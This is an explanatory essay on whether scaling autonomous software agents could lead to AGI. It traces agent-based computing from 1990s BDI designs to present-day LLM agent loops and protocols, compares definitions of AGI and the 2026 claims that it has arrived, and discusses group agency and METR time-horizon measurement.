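# Whether scaling autonomous software agents could lead to artificial general intelligence

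## What is agent-based computing, and what is an AI agent?

AI researchers disagree about whether autonomous software agents could become artificial general intelligence (AGI) if engineers scale them up. An agent here is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and checking the result. AGI is a system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people can. Some researchers expect general ability to arise from the way many limited agents combine, while others think it has to come from the trained model inside each agent.

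Since 2023 that model has usually been a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The idea of an agent is much older. In the early 1990s, software engineers were already writing about agent-based computing, the practice of building software as a set of autonomous, communicating agents, and much of today's vocabulary comes from their work.

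### A way of building software

Agent-based computing grew out of object-oriented programming. An object-oriented program consists of objects, which combine data with the procedures, called methods, that operate on it. Objects send one another messages, and the programmer can give the data and messages any meaning. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, kept the message passing but restricted what the data and messages could represent. Each agent's state consists of beliefs, commitments, capabilities and choices, and its messages come in set types such as inform, request, offer, promise and decline. Shoham borrowed these types from speech-act theory, the branch of philosophy that classifies utterances by what the speaker does with them. He says he coined the term "agent-oriented programming" in 1989.

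His main illustration is a car plant with a welding robot called Calvin, which has promised one employee ten car bodies for the day. When a second employee asks for four more special orders, Calvin declines because the new work would conflict with that promise, and the plant's coordinating program has to order a compromise. Calvin's refusal follows from a stored commitment, so nobody had to write a rule for that particular conflict.

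Shoham chose the mental vocabulary for engineering reasons and made no claim about machine minds. He granted that one could describe even a light switch as an agent that believes its owner wants current. That description is coherent but useless, because everyone already understands the switch in simpler terms. On his account, a component is an agent when a programmer chooses to analyse and control it in terms of beliefs and commitments. This is useful only for systems too complex to understand mechanically.

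Other researchers wanted a test that did not depend on the programmer's point of view. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, offered what they called a weak notion of agency, with four properties:

- Autonomy: the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some shared language.
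- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal and does not only respond to events.

Their stronger notion adds the beliefs and intentions that Shoham had in mind. The weak notion has lasted better, probably because it doesn't specify how an agent works internally. It also allows for degrees of agency. In the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge counts a thermostat as a trivial agent because it senses a room and acts on it unaided. He reserves "intelligent agent" for systems that combine reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability. Combining them is hard because a program has to pursue a goal long enough to finish, yet notice when the goal no longer makes sense.

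Jennings (2000), in *On agent-based software engineering*, argued for building software from agents because of how large systems are structured. These systems tend to be hierarchies of subsystems, and the parts within a subsystem interact far more often, and more predictably, than the subsystems do with one another. Interactions between subsystems are difficult to design because designers cannot list them all in advance. Jennings proposed letting components decide at run time which others to interact with and on what terms. This requires agents that interact in terms of goals instead of function calls, and an explicit record of each agent's peers, managers and teammates, which can change as the work proceeds.

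A factory that makes cars to individual order shows how agent-based control differs from the standard method. The standard method draws up one schedule for the whole plant, typically for a day. If a machine breaks, the controller must either take on the work of rescheduling or treat the old schedule as a rough guide. In the agent version, every part has an agent whose goal is to get the part through its list of operations, and every machine has an agent whose goal is to keep the machine's throughput high. The part agents negotiate with the machine agents for slots. If two parts are due to meet at a joining machine and one is late, its agent informs the other part's agent and they rearrange. Once the parts are joined, their agents negotiate as a single unit.

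Jennings credited factory systems of this kind with higher throughput and greater robustness, though he gave no figures, and he acknowledged that no quantitative data showed agents to be better than rival methods in general. He also acknowledged that interactions agents settle at run time are unpredictable, and that many such interactions together can produce collective behaviour that nobody can work out from the individual parts. Designers can restrain this with rigid protocols and fixed hierarchies, but these remove some of the flexibility that made agents attractive.

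### Objects, workflows and simulations

Three things that look like agent systems are worth keeping apart from them.

The programming concept closest to an agent is the object. Any object can run another object's public methods, whereas an agent's own decision procedure determines whether it complies with a request. An agent also has its own thread of control, so it can act without being called. Programmers can write refusals and timers into objects, but Wooldridge argues that the standard object model does not provide them.

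A fixed workflow differs from an agent in what happens when circumstances change. An ordinary procedure achieves its author's goal if its starting assumptions hold throughout the run and the goal stays worth reaching. Both conditions hold for a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, but not for a program that books flights while other people are booking the same seats. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes a similar distinction for systems built on LLMs. In a workflow, prewritten code determines which model call or tool comes next, whereas in an agent, the model directs the process. A program that has a model draft an outline, checks the outline against set criteria and then has the model write the document is a workflow, however capable the model. Anthropic advises developers to prefer the simpler option when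 it is sufficient, since agents cost more and their errors can compound.

Agent-based simulation and agent-based computing have similar names but different purposes. In agent-based simulation, a researcher tries to learn about something like a market or a city by letting simulated actors interact and studying the pattern that results. In agent-based computing, the aim is to get work done, such as landing aircraft or repairing code. Jennings noted that unexpected collective behaviour may make a social simulation more accurate, whereas designers of control systems usually want as little of it as possible. LLMs have made the two fields easier to confuse, because the same model can play a simulated townsperson or fix a program. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes systems such as Generative Agents that create varied populations of LLM-based characters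 to imitate human social life. Adding characters to such a system makes the simulation bigger but does not in itself make an agent more capable.

### The belief-desire-intention loop

The best-known classical design for an agent's internal structure is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning, the everyday process of deciding what to do and then how to do it. Beliefs are the agent's information about its environment. Desires are the options or objectives open to it, which may conflict. Intentions are the desires it has committed to.

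*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains why an agent needs that last category, intentions, when the world keeps changing as it works. Under classical decision theory, a program should recalculate the best action after each change, but the world changes again during the calculation. Conventional software runs its chosen procedure to the end regardless of what changes. An agent with a stored intention can take a middle course, keeping to its current choice and reconsidering only when something significant happens.

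In Wooldridge's version, one pass through the loop has four steps.

1. *Belief revision.* The agent takes the latest sensor input and its existing beliefs, B, and produces an updated set of beliefs.
2. *Option generation.* From those beliefs and its current intentions, I, it produces a set of desires, D: the courses of action now available. This step also breaks a broad intention into more concrete ones, until some correspond to actions the agent can perform at once.
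3. *Filtering.* From B, D and I it produces a new set of intentions. It drops those that have become impossible or cost more than they are worth, keeps the rest and may adopt new ones. Every member of the new set must come from I or D, so no intention appears from nowhere.
4. *Execution.* It picks an intention that corresponds to a directly executable action and performs it. The loop then starts again with fresh input.

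How often an agent should reconsider its decisions depends on how fast its environment changes. Wooldridge recounts experiments in which David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared "bold" agents, which never reconsidered, with "cautious" ones, which did so constantly. Bold agents did better when the environment changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When it changed fast, cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed new opportunities and intentions that could no longer succeed.

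The pure theory could not run on a real machine because it called for logical proofs over everything the agent's beliefs implied, and Rao and Georgeff acknowledged that these procedures were not computable. Working systems took their options from a library of handwritten plans. Each plan has a trigger (the event that makes it relevant), a precondition (the situation that must hold before it can run) and a body listing the actions or subgoals to carry out.

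With that simplification, the design could handle practical problems. OASIS, an air-traffic management system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995, gave each arriving aircraft its own agent and added others for sequencing, wind modelling and coordination, running up to seventy or eighty agents at a time. The sequencing agent kept to a landing order until all the aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer make its slot, and did not start over just because the wind shifted. People had to write down in advance everything these agents could do about aircraft, but the hand-written plans were easier to change than older code. Rao and Georgeff report that replacing Fortran rules with plans in an air-combat simulator cut the time needed to change a tactic from two months to less than a day.

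### The loop of a present-day agent

An LLM-based agent consists of a model that makes the decisions and a scaffold around it. The scaffold, also called a harness, is ordinary code that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop to run in. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. It contains general instructions, a list of available tools and their parameters, some facts about the computer (such as the current folder) and the user's request. The scaffold sends this to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to do something such as run a command. The scaffold, not the model, runs the command, then appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds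 of times for one request, and it ends when the model returns a final answer. Anthropic notes that developers commonly add other stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of iterations.

Memory in this design is mostly text. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed between calls, and Codex resends the accumulated conversation each time. The conversation must fit within the context window, which Bolin defines as the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. When a conversation passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Other scaffolds store material outside the window and fetch it when needed. Bădică and colleagues list libraries of reusable skills, records of past attempts and searchable collections of documents as examples.

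None of this is learning in the ordinary sense, because the basic loop does not provide continual learning, the ability to gain lasting new skills after training has ended. Bădică and colleagues draw a contrast with the expert systems of the 1980s, which answered questions from a store of explicit facts and rules. A user could permanently add a fact to such a system, but a fact typed into a prompt lasts only as long as it remains there, and changing the model itself requires costly retraining.

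For all the new parts, the form of the loop is old. Wooldridge's abstract agent is a function from the history of its environment to an action. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an LLM-based agent by a reasoning policy (normally the model), a set of possible tool calls, a memory and a decision function π. At step t, with history h, it runs as follows:

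- αₜ = π(hₜ): the agent chooses an action on the basis of its history so far.
- oₜ = E(αₜ): the environment E returns an observation.
- hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, αₜ, oₜ): the agent adds the action and the observation to its history.

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, concludes that "agentic AI" is a buzzword for what the field has long called intelligent agents, and that people who use the term overlook decades of research. This seems right about vocabulary and control flow. Bădică and colleagues make the same complaint, but they also point out that older agents ran on beliefs, goals and plans specified by programmers, whereas newer ones draw their behaviour from what the model learned in training, which nobody can easily inspect.

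A tool like Codex falls short of the 1990s description in one respect. Jennings's agents were continuously active, whereas Codex starts when a user enters a prompt, works alone until the task ends and then returns control to the user. It shows plenty of initiative during a task, but it does not begin another unless someone writes a scaffold that keeps prompting it.

### One bug, two designs

Suppose a website rejects a correct password whenever a customer types a capital letter in her email address, and an automated test reproduces the failure.

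To build a BDI agent for this, a programmer first decides what the agent can believe, in this case facts of the form "test X fails with error Y", and writes the sensor code that runs the tests and turns their output into such facts. Then she writes plans. One plan's trigger might be a new belief that a test fails. Its precondition would be that the failing line compares two pieces of text that differ only in capitalization, and its body would be to open the file, convert both sides of the comparison to lower case and rerun the test. At run time, belief revision records the failure, option generation finds the plans whose trigger and precondition match, the filter adopts one, and execution carries it out. If the test passes, the agent drops the intention as achieved. If not, it tries the next matching plan.

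This works, and anyone can read afterwards exactly why the agent did what it did. But the programmer had to foresee the fault. Suppose the comparison is correct and the fault is that an old import routine filled the database with mixed-case addresses. If no plan covers that, option generation returns an empty set and the agent stops. The programmer can add a plan without changing the others, which Rao and Georgeff rightly count as a strength of the design, but each new plan still covers only a fault she has foreseen. Builders of expert systems had already met this obstacle, which they called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and it is one reason hand-designed agents stayed in narrow domains.

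ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How OpenAI Codex Works* sketches how a present-day agent might handle a similar request: it reads several files, runs the existing tests to see what fails, edits the code, tests again, fixes an error reported by an automatic style checker and tests once more. In the login case, the model's first tool call might run the failing test. The scaffold returns the error text. The model then asks for the login file, finds nothing wrong with the comparison, searches the project for other code that writes email addresses and finds the import routine. It edits that routine, writes a small script to correct the stored records and reruns the tests. The model chooses these steps using what it learned about programming in training and what each tool returns, without a plan written in advance by the developer.

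| What the agent needs | BDI design | LLM-based design |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of the current state | Programmer defines each type of belief and the code that fills it in | Tool output, as text in the prompt |
| Candidate actions | Hand-written plan library | Tool calls that the model proposes |
| Knowledge of programming | Written into the plans | Acquired by the model in training |
| When to give up | Conditions set in code | The model's output, plus hard limits in the scaffold |
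| Loop, tools and permissions | Programmer | Programmer |

When Anthropic built an agent for a benchmark of real software bugs, its engineers spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. Once the agent had moved out of the project's main folder, the model kept making mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the current folder. The mistakes stopped when the engineers changed the tool to require full paths. Tests matter as much as tools, because the agent uses them to check whether its last edit worked. But tests have limits, and Anthropic still wants a person to check that a fix suits the wider system. The agent is also less transparent than the BDI version. The record of tool calls shows what it did, but there is no plan a reader could open to find out why.

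### Teams and the protocols that connect them

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or divide work. Kim and colleagues place the boundary at the number of separate decision loops. One model that criticises and revises its own draft is still a single agent, however many passes it makes. They distinguish four ways of arranging a team:

- *Independent.* Each agent works alone, and a program merges or selects among the outputs. Five agents might each attempt the login bug, and the program keeps a patch that passes the tests.
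- *Centralised.* An orchestrator, which is an agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results, stands between the workers. It might send one agent to reproduce the failure and another to search the database code.
- *Decentralised.* Agents exchange messages directly as peers, so the one that finds the import routine can alert the rest.
- *Hybrid.* An orchestrator directs the work, and the workers can also talk among themselves.

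The centralised layout can be rigid or flexible. In a flexible version that Anthropic calls orchestrator-workers, a central model decides on the subtasks after seeing the problem. This suits programming because nobody knows in advance how many files will need changing. Decentralised allocation also has a long history. In the Contract Net Protocol, which Jennings describes, an agent advertises a task, others submit bids, and the best bid wins.

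A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one history, but agents in a team have separate histories and must condense what they know into messages, which lose detail. This loss occurs in every multi-agent layout, and whether the additional agents are worth it depends heavily on the task.

Bădică and colleagues relay a concern among some veterans of the field that many of these teams, though sold as multi-agent systems, may lack real autonomy and social interaction. Wooldridge's test supports this concern, because a worker that carries out whatever its orchestrator sends behaves more like an object than an agent, at least towards the orchestrator. This need not make the team less useful, but older research on negotiation between self-interested agents may not apply to a swarm, a large team of dozens to thousands of agents that are often copies of one model.

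Agents also need standard ways to connect to tools and to one another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting to tools. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) says it began as a practical way to connect AI applications "to tools, data, and services". Without a standard, developers would have to write a separate connector for every pairing of an application with a service. Under MCP, the owner of a service runs a server that publishes a list of its tools. The scaffold copies the list into the prompt, the model requests a tool by name, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. Bolin gives the example of a server that supplies weather forecasts.

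Jennings described something similar in 2000, a wrapper that translates other agents' requests into calls an old program can handle. MCP differs in scale, with developers downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The version released that month moved MCP to a simple exchange of request and response, which makes servers easier to run in large numbers. MCP standardises the connection but leaves much of the safety to whoever runs the server. Codex, for instance, confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but not tools that arrive through MCP.

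The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to one another, including agents built by different companies. An agent publishes a machine-readable "agent card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task, follow the task's progress and collect the result, without either agent giving the other access to its memory or tools.

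Such protocols specify the format of a message but leave its contents largely free. Shoham's agents had a short list of message types with defined meanings, while LLM-based agents mostly write to each other in ordinary language. This lets them discuss anything, but Bădică and colleagues point out that it also brings back the ambiguity that formal agent languages were meant to remove.

### What "scaling agents" can mean

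People who speak of scaling agents may have any of four things in mind, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Scaling agents can mean giving them longer tasks, so that the same agent repeats its loop for hours or days instead of minutes. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a system completes half the time. The difficulties are those already present in the loop: the context window fills up, summaries drop details, and later steps build on early mistakes.

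Scaling can mean having agents do more kinds of task. An agent that handles code might also take on accounts, laboratory work or customer complaints. This sense of scaling is closest to the "general" in AGI. Protocols such as MCP make it easy to add tools, but a tool for filing tax returns does not give a model an understanding of tax law. Similarly, a long time horizon in programming is weak evidence of performance in other fields.

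Scaling can mean running more agents. A developer can start a thousand copies of an agent as easily as ten, if she can pay for the computation. But copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so the benefit of adding more depends on whether the task can be split into parts and whether the system has a way to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Scaling agents can also mean putting better models inside them. Codex can send its requests to any service that follows the same interface, so a developer can replace the model without changing the scaffold. The architecture stays the same, though the agent may be far more capable. New products tend to combine a newer model, a bigger team of agents and a longer time limit in the same release, which makes it unclear which change produced a higher score.

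## What would count as AGI, and could a group of agents qualify?

Whether any of these kinds of scaling could lead to AGI depends partly on what the term means, which researchers have never agreed on. The leading definitions use different criteria: the economic value of the work a system can do, the breadth and depth of its abilities, or how efficiently it learns new skills. Most were written with a single system in mind, so applying them to a team of agents takes some interpretation.

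### What the definitions measure

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, see some merit in this definition because it depends only on performance, whatever mechanism produces it, and because economic value gives evaluators something to measure. But some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. Laws or social objections could also keep a system from doing a job it is capable of, and its economic record would then understate its ability.

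Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer to grade systems on two scales, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so for English writing the comparison group is only people fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard. The "Competent" level starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th. They think "Competent AGI", which requires at least Competent performance on most cognitive tasks, best fits what people have usually meant by AGI. OpenAI's definition is stricter and fits the Exceptional level better. The DeepMind scheme excludes physical tasks but includes the ability to learn new skills. Morris and colleagues did not provide a benchmark or specify what share of tasks a system must pass.

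*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard and counts an AI as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as that person's. Its scoring system is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test data. It uses adapted human tests to score an AI in ten areas of ability, each worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

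| Area | Some of what the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, adaptation | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
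| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reaction times | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Both models are old now, but their profiles show a problem with the total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that averaging lets exceptional strength in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 with zero for long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because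 at least one of its scores is zero.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, allowing for its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience and how hard it is to generalise from these to the tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and go through similar experience, the more intelligent one gains more skill. Chollet argues against measuring skill alone because unlimited training or built-in knowledge can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it hardly generalises. His ARC-AGI benchmarks test systems on unfamiliar problems that people find easy.

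### Has AGI arrived?

In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he thought AGI had been achieved. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia CEO says AI can now make real money* (2026), Fridman had described AGI as an AI that could launch and run a company worth more than $1 billion, and Huang noted that this description didn't require the company to last. Huang pointed to OpenClaw, an open-source platform on which networks of agents build software together. But he doubted that such networks could do everything a company does. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

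The claims grew stronger in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In the spring he had said he was "70 to 80% there". Huang announced the same month as Astra's release that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man defined AGI or specified a test for it in his September statement.

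Others disagreed within days. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the announcement premature. The institute, which Legg helps direct, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. It says current systems still fail at some basic tasks, though it expects those gaps to close soon. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) collects a wider range of views. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years ago with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can be given an open-ended range of requests. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, has used Astra and finds it fast but lacking a creative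 spark.

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Agüera y Arcas requires breadth and little else, whereas Morris and colleagues, replying to an earlier version of his argument, said that a system must also be reliable. Bach's complaint and Chollet's definition both concern efficiency, and Huang's March claim was about money. Two of these people could agree on what a model can do and still disagree on whether it is AGI. Goertzel's complaint, however, is about what Astra can do.

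In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several definitions of AGI to test the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only when task performance alone was the standard. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the Hendrycks scoring and Chollet's measure, and could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the evidence has since changed. In 2025 the best competition entry solved 24% of a private set of ARC-AGI problems. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments and has to infer the goal, and 99.9% with different connecting software. It also needed fewer actions than the median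 human baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even a saturated score would not prove AGI. Counting actions measures how efficiently Astra learns in a new environment, but it leaves out the enormous amount of earlier training, which Chollet's definition also takes into account. The higher of the two scores came from using an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests. This change to the scaffold added 37 points, so it isn't obvious whether the score belongs to the model alone or to the model and scaffold together.

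The AGI Society met the same difficulty with two models. In September OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The society declined to credit Astra with the combined achievement, which is reasonable when the claim is about Astra alone, but someone could make the same claim about the pair.

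### When a group is one agent

Philosophers have studied a similar question about human organisations. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that companies, churches and states can be genuine agents over and above their members. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List writes that what he calls an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings accordingly. These conditions closely match the beliefs, desires and actions of the BDI agents of the 1990s, and they don't require a single brain or program.

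List argues that some groups really meet these conditions, and he starts from how social scientists explain behaviour. Economists treat firms as pursuing profit, and international relations scholars treat states as strategic players, because they cannot otherwise make good sense of what firms and states do. List argues that if an explanation requires a property, we have a provisional reason to believe the property is real. The same reasoning excludes many collections of people, such as the pedestrians on a street, because nobody explains their behaviour by a joint purpose. Workers on strike together do coordinate, but on his account they remain separate agents. A group whose members disagree can still qualify if treating it as an agent explains its overall behaviour.

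By this standard, some teams of software agents probably qualify. For example, an orchestrator might keep a shared record of a project, hold a goal for weeks and assign workers to pursue it. An observer would predict the team's next step more easily from its goal and record than from the state of each worker. A million assistants answering unrelated questions would be more like the pedestrians.

Group agency does not require general ability, however, since a team with one narrow goal could meet all three conditions. General ability might also appear without group agency. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, say that limited agents could form something like a company, but could also trade in something like a market, where prices combine what the participants know. They use the term "patchwork AGI" for the general intelligence of a network whose members each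 lack it, and say it may be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. DeepMind's levels would be hard to apply to a whole market, because an evaluator needs something to give the tasks to.

### The company comparison and its weakness

Tomašev and colleagues compare a network of agents to a modern research institute, which can solve interdisciplinary problems that no single polymath could. Lockley extends the comparison in a 2026 essay, arguing that AGI should be judged at the level of systems. He cites the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation teams on naval vessels and found that the knowledge needed to pilot the ship was spread across people, instruments and procedures, with no crew member having all of it. Lockley's other examples include the East India Company, which governed hundreds of millions of people although no official understood all of its operations.

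One objection is that all these organisations borrow their intelligence from their members. List suggests that one can interpret group agency as a special case of artificial intelligence, since a corporation is a goal-directed agent that is not a human being. On that view, if all of a corporation's abilities counted, a large company would have been an AGI long before computers existed. Hardly anyone would accept that, presumably because people do the company's thinking. When its procedures don't cover a situation, an employee notices and works out what to do. Lockley accepts that his historical cases, which all involve coordination among people who were already generally intelligent, cannot settle whether narrower agents would produce the same result.

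The comparison shows that organisation can extend general intelligence to problems too large for one person to hold in mind, but not that it can create general intelligence where the members have none.

Still, these agents aren't narrow in the way a calculator is. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Agents in a network would only have to cover one another's gaps, which is easier than producing general ability from nothing, and specialists with different training and tools might manage it. The objection still fully applies where every member has the same gap. A thousand copies of GPT-5, for instance, would all have lacked long-term memory storage.

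### A test for collective AGI

Tomašev and colleagues propose a way to recognise a patchwork AGI. The network must routinely solve tasks that none of its members can solve alone, and must do so across enough cognitive domains to meet some threshold for general intelligence. They suggest monitoring the hardest tasks that the best teams can complete, the rate at which new collaborations produce new abilities, and the emergence of stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily. They warn that a network's abilities could accumulate gradually, so there may be no clear moment when it becomes an AGI.

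The requirement that no member can do the task alone is easier to meet than it sounds. In the paper's main example, an orchestrator produces a financial report by sending one agent to search for news and company filings, another to extract figures from the filings and a third to run code that analyses the trends. The paper describes financial analysis as a capability of the team that no member has. But this may be true only because each agent has a different tool. A single agent like Codex can already search, read documents and run code in one loop. If one member could write the report after receiving the other members' tools, the team is only making up for its designer's decision to split the tools between agents. A stricter test would give the strongest member all the team's tools and as much computation as the whole team uses, and count only the tasks that the team can do and that member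 still can't.

Breadth is a separate problem, because the test relies on a threshold for general intelligence but doesn't supply one. Its result therefore depends on which of the disputed definitions is used. A network might pass the stricter version in programming and mathematics, where many current teams work, without showing anything about its learning or social judgement. The test also detects only patchwork AGI. If one member became generally intelligent and could do everything the network could, the network would fail even though it contained an AGI.

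### People inside the network

A network of agents can hire people, which could make it trivial for the network to qualify as AGI. Any system can do whatever humans can do if it is free to ask a human. As an extreme case, Morris and colleagues classify Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people carry out small tasks on request, as "General Non-AI". It can handle a wide range of work, but only because people do it.

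Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a network that includes people may still count as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the people do only narrow, highly specialised tasks or physical ones, while the agents alone set the objectives and coordinate the work. Some arrangements that people call collective AGI would not meet even this weaker standard. Gulf News describes Huang's billion-dollar company as the product of agents "guided by humans". Tomašev and colleagues also imagine a mature economy of agents in which people mainly orchestrate and verify the work, which seems to conflict with their condition that the agents do the coordinating.

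Suppose a network of agents is trying to develop a better battery. It could hire a technician to assemble test cells and still qualify as AGI, since most definitions leave out physical work. It could also pay a patent lawyer for an opinion on one clause, as a human engineer would. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help among the abilities that a general system needs. But if the network also pays a chemist to review the results each week and choose the next experiment, the chemist is directing the research, and the general intelligence is mostly the chemist's rather than the network's.

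Narrow tasks can have the same effect if there are enough of them. An agent could split the entire battery project into ten thousand small questions, post them on Mechanical Turk and assemble the answers. It would technically satisfy the weaker category, because it set the objective and coordinated the work, even though people did nearly all the thinking. A better test is what would happen if the people were unavailable. If the network would still finish, but later or at greater expense, their help is a convenience. If it would fail at every task that requires a certain ability, such as judging whether a result makes sense, then people are supplying that ability and the network should get no credit for it.

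Genewein and colleagues address the reverse of this problem when they define superintelligence as outperforming large groups of human experts. Humans could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues imagine the experts working for ten years with only the technology of 2010. Evaluators of a network could similarly bar it from consulting people about any task in the test.

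### Which definitions favour the agent route

The definition in OpenAI's charter is the most favourable to collectives. It refers to "systems" in the plural and sets no conditions on how they work internally, so a company staffed by agents could qualify by outperforming people at most paid work. The requirement that systems be "highly autonomous" is harder to meet, and would exclude networks that depend on human direction. A looser standard, such as Huang's briefly successful company, would be easier for agents to meet, but it has little to do with generality. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent.

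DeepMind's levels also largely allow for teams, because Morris and colleagues judge what a system can do, not how it does it. Genewein and colleagues, who define AGI as the Competent level, compare the system with a single median human, which favours a large team. A thousand agents that together matched one ordinary adult across most cognitive tasks would meet the standard, even though a thousand adults would accomplish far more. Learning new skills is the difficult requirement. A network could add a specialist whenever it encountered unfamiliar work, but someone would first have to train that specialist.

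A network of agents would find it harder to qualify under the Hendrycks scoring. It could earn points in ten areas by using ten specialists and a program that sends each question to the right one. But many of the tasks combine abilities. Following a film, for instance, takes sight, hearing and working memory together, so the specialists would have to exchange a lot of information quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues also distrust "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area conceals a weakness in another. Their examples are long context windows and searchable document stores that stand in for long-term memory, both of which are standard in agent scaffolds. They do allow for modular designs, and suggest that real long-term memory might be an added module, provided that it keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience.

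Chollet's definition is the hardest for a network of agents to meet. A network of specialists starts with a great deal of knowledge, because each member brings its own training and the designers add plans, tools and rules for dividing the work. All of this counts as priors or experience, so even an impressive range of skills would be little evidence of general intelligence. To qualify, the network would have to become good at an unfamiliar kind of problem with little practice, without anyone adding a member that already knew how to solve it.

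## Can agents do a whole job?

Agents can now finish software tasks that used to take a skilled person a day or more, though the evidence for other kinds of work is weaker. People who expect agents to lead to AGI usually start from such results and argue that a large enough collection of agents might eventually do everything people do. But employers mostly hire people for jobs, which are harder to hand over than the tasks that make them up.

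### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures a time horizon. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task under similar conditions, and an automatic check scores the result. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is:

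p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

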